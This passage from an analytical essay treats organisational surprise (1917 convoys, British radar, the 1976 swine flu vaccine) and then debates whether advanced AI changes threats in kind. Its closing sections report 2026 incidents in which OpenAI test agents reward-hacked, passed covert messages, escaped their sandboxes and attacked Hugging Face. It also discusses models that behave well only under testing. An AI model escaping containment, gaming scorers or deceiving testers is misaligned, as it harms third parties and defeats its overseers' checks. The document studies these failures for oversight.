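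Posen and Rosen both found support for their theories in British air defence. Inskip overruled the Air Staff, as Posen would expect. Dowding was a senior officer with a conventional career, and the air force had been working on ground control for years before ministers took an interest, as Rosen would expect. The evidence for a new career path, which Rosen would also expect, is weaker. Fighter Command, created in 1936, gave officers who specialised in defence a route to promotion, but Dowding lost his post in November 1940, weeks after a former head of Bomber Command took charge of the air force. Neither theory obviously accounts for Rowe, Tizard and Watson-Watt, who were civilians but not political leaders. They worked inside or alongside the ministry and had a technical solution that neither the politicians nor the officers could have produced.

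### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one recruit died. Most of the influenza was A/Victoria, a type that was already common. But in mid-February laboratories identified swine flu in samples from five soldiers, including the one who had died. Most people under 50 had no antibodies against this virus, and experts believed it was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic.

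Manufacturers had just made about 20 million doses of vaccine against A/Victoria. That vaccine would have given no useful protection against swine flu, however many doses were made. A swine flu pandemic would therefore have been a change in kind for the season's plan, although officials knew how to make and give a different vaccine.

The Army's investigators looked hard for more cases. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 confirmed cases, including the death, and estimates that about 230 recruits caught the virus, or 142 on a stricter count. None of the patients had been near pigs, so the virus had passed between people. But it disappeared from Fort Dix in February. Investigators documented 301 influenza infections outside the fort, all of them A/Victoria.

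*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), commissioned by the following administration's health secretary, describes what officials did next. On 10 March the government's advisers on immunisation met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody said a number aloud. Some were influenced by a theory that pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, with the next due around 1979. The theory rested on only two intervals, between the pandemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

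One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, Alexander asked seriously and got no answer. The CDC's director, David Sencer, and his staff had already rejected storage. A flu shot takes two weeks to work but the infection takes only a few days, so they feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond.

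In a memorandum, Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole population, about 213 million people, in three months. The manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, and because of their egg supply they needed to know within two weeks whether to produce it. Sencer applied the same deadline to the decision to vaccinate, although that decision could have waited.

The danger also sounded greater as the warning passed to more senior officials. Sencer's memorandum replaced the advisers' private odds with the phrase "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Yet a 2% chance of a pandemic, with a 2% chance that it would be as severe as the one in 1918, gives a 1 in 2,500 chance of a pandemic that severe.

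On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of experts to raise their hands if they supported the programme, and everyone did. He then offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came. One of those present later regretted not telling Ford that they should wait until the threat was real. Alexander was not on the guest list. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, standing between Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million.

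Vaccination began on 1 October, after trouble with children's doses and insurance. Eleven days later, several states stopped vaccinating because three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died soon after their shots, apparently by coincidence. In November, doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people in eleven weeks. During that time, only one human case of swine flu had appeared that could not be traced directly to pigs.

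*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) describes a national search that found 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October and January, including 532 who had recently had the vaccine. Some of those 532 would have become ill anyway. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a rate of about 10 extra cases per million people vaccinated, and *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, a later review, gives 4.9 to 5.9. For 40 to 45 million people, these rates imply roughly 200 to 450 extra cases. The estimate officials had in January 1977, a 1 in 2 million risk of death, implies about 20 deaths.

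### Whether the swine flu decision was wrong

Neustadt and Fineberg listed seven faults in the decision, including specialists' overconfidence in theories "spun from meagre evidence" and a failure to prepare for reconsideration. They thought the government should have made the vaccine in the spring and tied vaccination to a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They would also have made officials write down what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. The only condition Ford had announced was that a pandemic was possible. As long as his advisers told him in July that it still was, he had no reason to change course.

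*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) defends the decision on the ground that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme, also say that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918. This is hard to accept, because the second fact listed in Sencer's memorandum was the virus's relation to the 1918 pandemic, and the memorandum gave the number of Americans that pandemic had killed. Sencer and Millar concede, however, that starting to vaccinate on the evidence from Fort Dix alone is open to serious question. But Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who had publicised the eleven-year theory, maintains in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that immediate vaccination was the right policy given the science of the time.

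Their case is stronger than the newspapers' word "fiasco" suggests. If a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, a 2% chance of one means 1,000 deaths on average, far more than the vaccine caused. Some sceptics claimed that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. That may be optimistic, since the actual programme reached only about a fifth of the population in eleven weeks. But people would have been more willing to get vaccinated against a disease they could see spreading.

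Never revising the estimate is harder to defend. By October the southern hemisphere had been through its winter without an outbreak. If a pandemic virus had a 90% chance of causing an outbreak somewhere by then, the advisers' 2% should have fallen to about 0.2%, and even 20% should have fallen to about 2.4%. Counting only deaths, vaccination might still have been worthwhile at these odds, but the case for storing the vaccine and watching for outbreaks was much stronger than it had been in March. Stopping a programme that the president had personally launched was also harder than not starting one.

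### Five conditions for recognising a shift

Five things seem to help an organisation recognise a change in kind and act on it. They are inferences from a few cases chosen with their outcomes already known, so they are closer to a checklist worth trying than to a finding.

| Condition | Convoys, 1917 | Air defence, 1934–1937 | Swine flu, 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival model already worked out | Yes: the convoy's supporters could say where ships would be safe | Partly: faster bombers would outrun any warning by sound | Yes: a repeat of 1918 |
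| A discriminating indicator | Losses among escorted and unescorted ships | None about the enemy; Daventry tested the remedy | A second outbreak, which nobody made a condition |
| A path from the observer to someone with authority | Henderson to Lloyd George | Rowe to Wimperis, Tizard and Dowding | Open to those who were alarmed, closed to Alexander |
| A false alarm that can be afforded | Yes: one trial convoy | Yes: one test flight | For making the vaccine, but less so for injecting it |
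| A substitute response ready to use | Yes: an old method and some destroyers | No: radar did not yet exist | Yes: a new vaccine |

A rival model is probably necessary, since people can hardly look for signs of something they have never described. But it also makes false alarms possible. The officials of 1976 had a vivid rival model, and several had heard family stories about 1918. The Israeli army also had one, Hamas's own plan, but did very little with it.

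The swine flu and convoy cases both began with an alarming theory, but they differed most clearly in their indicators. Supporters of convoys could point to whether ships were sinking. In 1976, the best indicator was whether the swine flu virus appeared anywhere else. For eight months it did not, but no one had agreed in advance to act on that evidence.

In 1976 the alarm reached people in authority, if anything, too easily. News from a laboratory in Atlanta reached a presidential press conference in less than six weeks. The objection did not get nearly as far, so it would be better to ask whether doubts can reach the decision-maker as easily as alarms. On United 93 the passengers who had worked out what was happening could act on it themselves, so they hardly needed to reach a decision-maker.

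Both successes depended largely on a small first step. Jellicoe could approve one convoy without believing that convoys would win the war, and Dowding could pay for a demonstration without believing in radar. A small first step also eases the trade-off between false alarms and delay, because people can act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do little harm. Officials in 1976 could have done the same by treating manufacture as the first step and vaccination as the second.

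British air defence fits these conditions badly. Rowe recognised that the existing response was failing before there was anything to replace it, and his warning led to the search that produced radar. A ready substitute therefore can't be necessary for recognition, but without one, recognition may come too late to help. Britain had about five years before the bombers came, whereas the controllers on 11 September had less than two hours.

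A fair test would also need cases where all five conditions held and nobody noticed the shift, or where none held and somebody noticed anyway. Without such cases, we cannot tell how much each condition contributes.

### Experiments on organised disagreement

Organisations often try to create a rival model by appointing somebody to argue against the plan. In an experiment published in 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues had small groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Judges rated the recommendations better when groups used a devil's advocate or debated two opposed plans than when they looked for consensus. The consensus groups were happier with the result and more willing to work together again, which may help explain why managers avoid the other methods.

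A person who really disagrees seems to work better than one who has been assigned to disagree. In studies published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more original ideas, while people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that genuine disagreement also did more than a devil's advocate to make groups look for information on both sides. These findings are consistent with the experience of Israel's devil's advocate unit, whose warnings readers could discount because arguing was its job. They also suggest that the 1976 meetings needed a real dissenter like Alexander more than someone assigned to argue his position.

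In a *premortem*, people imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. One of the senior health staff described almost the same exercise to Neustadt and Fineberg, a day spent "brainstorming Murphy's Law", and thought it would have caught much of what went wrong. The evidence usually cited for the method is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues. It measured the reasons people gave for imaginary events, so it could not check whether those reasons were correct, although management writers cite it as showing that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the causes of future outcomes. A 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott and colleagues, using a university's plan for an influenza epidemic, found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment did not show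 that they then made a better plan.

The evidence on red teams is even weaker. The term covers everything from hackers hired to break into a computer network to officers who play the enemy in a war game, so a result from one kind may not apply to another. Researchers have also run few controlled experiments on any of them. The best-known example is a case history from Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and sank sixteen American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

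## The argument that advanced AI changes the threat in kind

The case for preparing now for advanced AI has four premises:

1. Present protections rest on assumptions that advanced AI would break, so more of the same protection would not be enough.
2. Institutions will be slow to see this.
3. If they wait for the first serious harm, their correction will come too late or cost too much.
4. They can do something useful beforehand.

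The argument needs all four premises. If governments and companies can enlarge their present protections, they don't need new ones. If they will notice the shift promptly, or can easily correct their mistakes afterwards, they can wait. And if nothing they do in advance would help, they lose nothing by waiting. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give all four only about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). A 24% chance could still justify a modest precaution, for the same reason that the officials with the fault reports should act before they think a shift is likely.

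### What present protections take for granted

Criminal law deters people who want to avoid prison, but it does not deter an AI agent that breaks into a computer while pursuing a task, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Longer sentences would not change what the agent does, so for deterrence, the move from human attackers to AI agents looks like a change in kind.

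Liability is more promising, because a court can make a company pay for harm that nobody intended. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies' incentives and safety rules to deal with most accidents. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the best-known case against treating AI as something radically new, gives self-driving cars as an example. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and fell behind.

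Stricter liability probably works for ordinary accidents but fails for the very largest, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it bears at most 5% of the cost, and doubling the court award wouldn't make it pay more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a careless company's bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had already destroyed civilisation.

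People who defend computer networks have relied on attackers being fairly scarce and slow. Suppose a hospital installs security updates once a month, and flaws in its software become public at random times. If attackers need 20 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, each flaw leaves the hospital exposed for an average of 1.7 days. If AI lets them do it in one day, the average rises to 14. A hospital with enough staff to update weekly could bring the average back down to about two and a half days, so for that hospital this is a change in degree.

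Many organisations don't have the staff to defend their systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 update from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They expect a rough transition but point out that defenders have been through something similar. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and got more out of the tools.

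Scarce expertise has also helped to protect people from biological weapons. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, worries that chatbots could advise groups that could not otherwise develop such weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen synthetic biology orders more strictly. Stricter screening would help wherever the attacker's knowledge came from, so this also looks like a change in degree, unless AI becomes good at finding ways round the screening.

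Advanced AI most threatens the assumption that a tool does not act against the person testing it. Developers test a model before release and hold it back if it does something dangerous. Engineers can test bridges this way because a bridge carries the same load whether or not anyone is measuring. But if an AI system can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test, a dangerous system is as likely to pass as a safe one. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand passes would not change the odds that the system is safe.

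Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models. They call it a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and say that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep monitoring after release. These checks could work where tests of behaviour fail, but a developer that has only behavioural tests would have to build them rather than just run more tests.

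Their other reason for confidence is weaker. They imagine someone sending a robot to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible", and the robot breaking traffic laws or stealing to obey. They argue that its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This is a good reply to the fear of a clumsy, over-literal machine, but a deceptive system would do the small jobs well, so its owners would not have that reason to shut it down.

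Finally, safety in most industries depends on studying failures and fixing them. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading. Learning from failures works if people survive them, can find the cause, and can apply the lesson before the technology changes. If a self-driving car misread a junction, more investigators would help, but much less so if the developer had replaced the model twice before they finished their report.

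### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important and expect its effects to resemble those of electricity or the internet, unfolding over decades. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners redesigned them around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

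People adopt AI more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous, often with good reason. The company Epic offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point the doctor probably already suspected an infection.

They also think there are few real tasks where AI alone would do much better than people who use AI. On some tasks, such as forecasting elections, they think people are already almost as accurate as chance allows. If that is right, people can control AI with methods that engineers already understand, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI in these ways.

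*Catastrophic misalignment* is a disaster that an AI system causes by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that research might show its true probability to be zero. An example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. By contrast, more measurements would probably not settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

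Their view of defence bears most directly on whether the threat has changed in kind, and it implies that AI has changed it only in degree. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They think defenders should strengthen these measures against attackers who use AI, but that "the fundamental approach remains valid".

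Kapoor and Narayanan add that acting on a mistaken belief that AI changes the threat in kind would do harm. If a government lets only a few companies have powerful models, it concentrates power and deprives defenders of tools. Governments enforced nuclear non-proliferation with a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and they could at least control enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

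The essay explicitly leaves out military AI and describes what its authors consider the median outcome. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance could agree with nearly all of it.

Their later work narrows the claim in two ways. The May 2026 update limits their argument about slow adoption to jobs and the economy, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Against misuse, they rely instead on defenders keeping up. In July, Narayanan (2026) told a conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". In his summary, which Machine Learning Times (2026) reprinted, he names *recursive self-improvement*, where AI systems build better AI systems, as one way this could happen. He takes the possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it.

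### What the critics say

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group disagrees with them most about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. It also objects that they studied the most cautious users of AI, when theboldest users will determine how fast it spreads. Two days before the group began writing, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it questions.

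The group also cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't address the point about working hours. The stronger reply is that average adoption may not matter. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already want to use AI, know how to use their own models, and have little regulation to slow them down.

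The group responds to the two decades spent developing self-driving cars by noting that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. If people can learn from so little experience, the slow progress may reflect the inefficiency of present AI systems more than any limit the world imposes. This argument seems fair for driving but is less convincing for drug trials, where researchers must wait to see what happens to the patients however quickly they learn.

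The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since neither predicts a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project expects smooth growth that becomes very steep. Narayanan now says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, so much of the dispute is about whether AI research will speed itself up sharply. Deceptive systems are a separate problem, because a model could mislead its testers without helping to build a successor.

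The journalist Derek Thompson takes a position between them. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he answers yes for jobs so far and no for safety, because new dangers emerge that even the developers did not foresee. These answers are consistent. The V-2 was a change in kind for London's gun crews but not for its rescue squads, and AI could likewise be an ordinary problem for an employment ministry and a new kind of problem for those who test the models.

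Some people who build AI also say it isn't normal. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) suggests that AI systems may soon be smart enough to develop their own successors. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he knows the work first-hand but also has a commercial interest in people thinking it momentous.

### Base rates and the claim that AI is different

*Base rates*, or how often something has happened in similar cases, mostly favour the sceptics. New machines have repeatedly raised fears of permanent mass unemployment that did not come true, general-purpose technologies have taken decades to spread, and no tool has yet escaped its makers' control for good. People who fear advanced AI reply to each example that AI is different, because a sufficiently capable system would find a way round whatever held earlier technologies back.

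The objection is that this reply could be used to dismiss any base rate. Nobody can observe the future system, so defenders of the reply can always assume it will be capable enough to overcome the next obstacle. If today's AI disappoints, they can say the dangerous kind has not arrived, and if it impresses, they can say the dangerous kind is on the way. A theory that predicts both results equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither result should raise anyone's confidence in it.

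This is a serious criticism of some versions of the argument, but a base rate is a good guide only while the process behind it stays the same. Decades of hijackings had shown that hijackers bargain, and that record was accurate for hijackers who wanted to live. Admiral Nimitz also relied on a base rate when he said in 1945 that people had found a counter to every weapon. Bernard Brodie could reasonably set it aside because he explained what had changed and gave numbers that critics could check.

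It seems fair to hold claims about AI to the same standard. People who say a precedent no longer applies should name the mechanism that has changed and what they would expect to see if they were right. Claims about deceptive behaviour in tests meet this standard reasonably well because researchers can look for that behaviour, but the claim that a superintelligent system would overcome any obstacle does not.

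The base rate from the sceptic's precedents can still supply a starting probability, which other evidence can outweigh. Suppose that only one in 50 claims of a change in kind turns out to be true. Four independent observations, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would then raise the probability from 2% to about 62%.

People have also generally been poor at predicting technology, a point made by the law professor Matthew Tokson and reported in *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026). That record should make people doubt confident forecasts of catastrophe, but also the forecast that AI will follow the path of electricity.

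### How slow institutions are likely to be

The histories of the Israeli army, the British health department and the Federal Reserve support the premise that institutions will be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They complain of "sclerosis" in the American federal government and say it has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing and transparency.

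But institutions can be slow to act on a threat they have already recognised. American state legislatures considered 700 bills about AI in 2024 alone, so they can hardly have overlooked it. Institutions also sometimes see a shift too soon, as American health officials did in 1976. A narrower and more plausible premise is that officials may know AI matters but fail to notice which of their protections it has made useless. For example, a safety regulator could require twice as many tests without asking whether the system behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

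Both camps can also absorb contrary evidence. In their post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that opposed worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had moved readers towards their view. They were right that one release proves little. But anyone who dismisses each release for that reason, without ever considering them together, is repeating the mistake of the officials who explained away every fault report.

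### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest argument that learning from mistakes could become too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of the century after 1925 had arrived within ten years. The United States would have started the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

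The danger is that technology would speed up while people still thought, argued and held meetings at the old pace. If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. In the paper's other version of the thought experiment, technology advances as it really did but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed delays. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

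MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's progress in under a decade is likely. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Together these amount to more than a tenfold increase each year, and improvements made after the main training may add another factor of three.

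To see why such growth could surprise people, suppose human researchers do 100 units of work, growing by 4% a year, and AI does one unit, growing tenfold a year.

| Year | Human research | AI research | Total | Growth in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 114 | 13% |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 83% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 1,112 | 434% |

AI's own growth never changes, but for the first year anyone watching the total would see little out of the ordinary.

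The example assumes that AI can replace researchers in every part of their work. If it can't, the parts left to people limit the speedup. When AI does 90% of a project a thousand times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes about ten times faster, which is just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If a third of the work stays at human speed, the project goes about three times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be slower in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the most valuable kinds of knowledge depend on such experiments. Neither side has measured how much research does.

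Correction could come too late even without such a speed-up. Bales assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no single power or AI system dominates. He describes a *polycrisis*, in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth make each other worse until they amount to a catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

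Slow adoption can also make faults harder to correct. A hospital or bank that has spent ten years rebuilding its work around an AI system can't easily switch it off when it finds a fault. The slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor gives people time to learn, but it may also leave them heavily dependent on AI before they discover what is wrong with it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for all of them. In one of their illustrative sequences, a dangerous process has real effects, spreads widely, escapes intervention, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, and defeats every attempt at recovery. They decline to give probabilities, but if each of the sequence's six transitions had a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of reaching the last outcome would be under 2%. At 90% each,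 it would be 53%. The premise requires much less than extinction, though, because learning from a failure that disabled hospitals across a country for a month would already involve severe harm.

### Whether preparation can help

The two camps are closest on the fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest now in *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse want early work because some opportunities are temporary. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will hold it.

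Researchers disagree about how far ahead anyone can usefully plan. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could have thought about what an industrial society would need but could not have predicted electricity. This comparison weakens the case for detailed plans for a particular superintelligent system, but not the case for measures that help in many possible futures. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends preserving options because nobody knows what transformative AI would be able to do.

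The camps also differ over measures that would help if AI is a normal technology and hurt if it isn't. Making powerful models widely available, for example, would give more people the means to defend themselves in the first case but spread the danger in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor say compromise doesn't solve this. So the premise is sound for some preparations, but for others it depends on the disputed question of whether AI is a normal technology.

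### What the measurements of 2026 suggest

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

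In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which the newest model had already reached. At a doubling time of four months, models would get from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year, but METR could not reliably confirm this with the same tasks.

Success half the time is also a low standard. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-authored by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A hospital can't use an agent that fails half the time, but an attacker often can, because five independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Unreliability may therefore hold back useful applications more than harmful ones.

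In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

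AI progress sped up in 2024 and has since been steady at about 14 or 15 points a year, according to an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. If both sets of figures are roughly right, AI has taken over a good deal of AI research without yet making the results arrive faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but the table of research effort shows the same pattern in its first year, so it is only weak evidence against a later acceleration.

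All these figures describe what AI can do. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with society's capacity to monitor and restrain it, and admit that there is no agreed measure of either. Evidence about capability alone can't show whether existing protections will hold.

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are answering different questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical date for the first general AI system was mid-2030 in February 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. By July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, although the models had improved greatly in between. The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition and reported a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming such a system arrives this century, but it has also said that these experts seem to be underestimating progress. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Clark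 put the chance of an AI system having built its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Because the forecasts vary so much, it would be unwise to base a plan on any one date.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Higher test scores, more investment and more users hardly help to decide between the two views, since both predict them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect capabilities to keep increasing. The observations below are more useful for telling the two views apart.

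| Observation | If AI is normal technology | If it is a change in kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pace of progress as AI does more of the research | Stays near its recent trend because other work becomes the bottleneck | Rises and keeps rising |
| Losses from AI-assisted attacks on well-defended organisations | Fall when they spend more on familiar defences | Keep growing however much they spend |
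| Systems' behaviour after release | Resembles their behaviour in tests, and inspection catches most exceptions | Differs when they can tell that nobody is testing them, and inspection misses it |
| Incidents after a company has fixed the cause | That sort of incident becomes rare | Similar incidents recur by new routes |
| Persuasion and political forecasting | Trained people with simple tools keep up | AI does much better |

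The last row comes from a testable prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks less secure. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is not quite the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because people often give to charity willingly, but they probably would not have predicted the result.

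The pace of research would be the most informative indicator for the dispute about self-improvement, but it might not give a clear result until there was little time left to act on it. The indicators in the second and fourth rows can give results earlier. They also test directly whether enlarging a response still works, and they don't require agreement about what intelligence is. An insurer could track the second by comparing what its customers spend on security with what they lose. Evidence on the fourth includes a recurrence in September 2026, when an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions two months after the attack on Hugging Face. However, a single recurrence can't show whether the company's repairs were too small or of the wrong kind.

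## How AI companies and governments responded to the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions several times between May and September 2026. The company made repairs in July, August and September, and later published much of what it had assumed beforehand. Its reports can't fully settle whether the repairs were too small or of the wrong kind, but they are much better evidence on that question than the further failures alone.

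### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, to contain the models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI stresses that the agents were searching for solutions online, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.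 According to METR, the agents gained nothing from the attack because they already had answers the scorer would have accepted.

The first signs had come two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test in which agents were passing messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline. They fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents had new ways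 to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. By then it had stopped the test, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

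Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair excuse for overlooking a stray note in May, but a weaker one for 27 June, when staff had seen what the agents were doing and considered whether to stop them.

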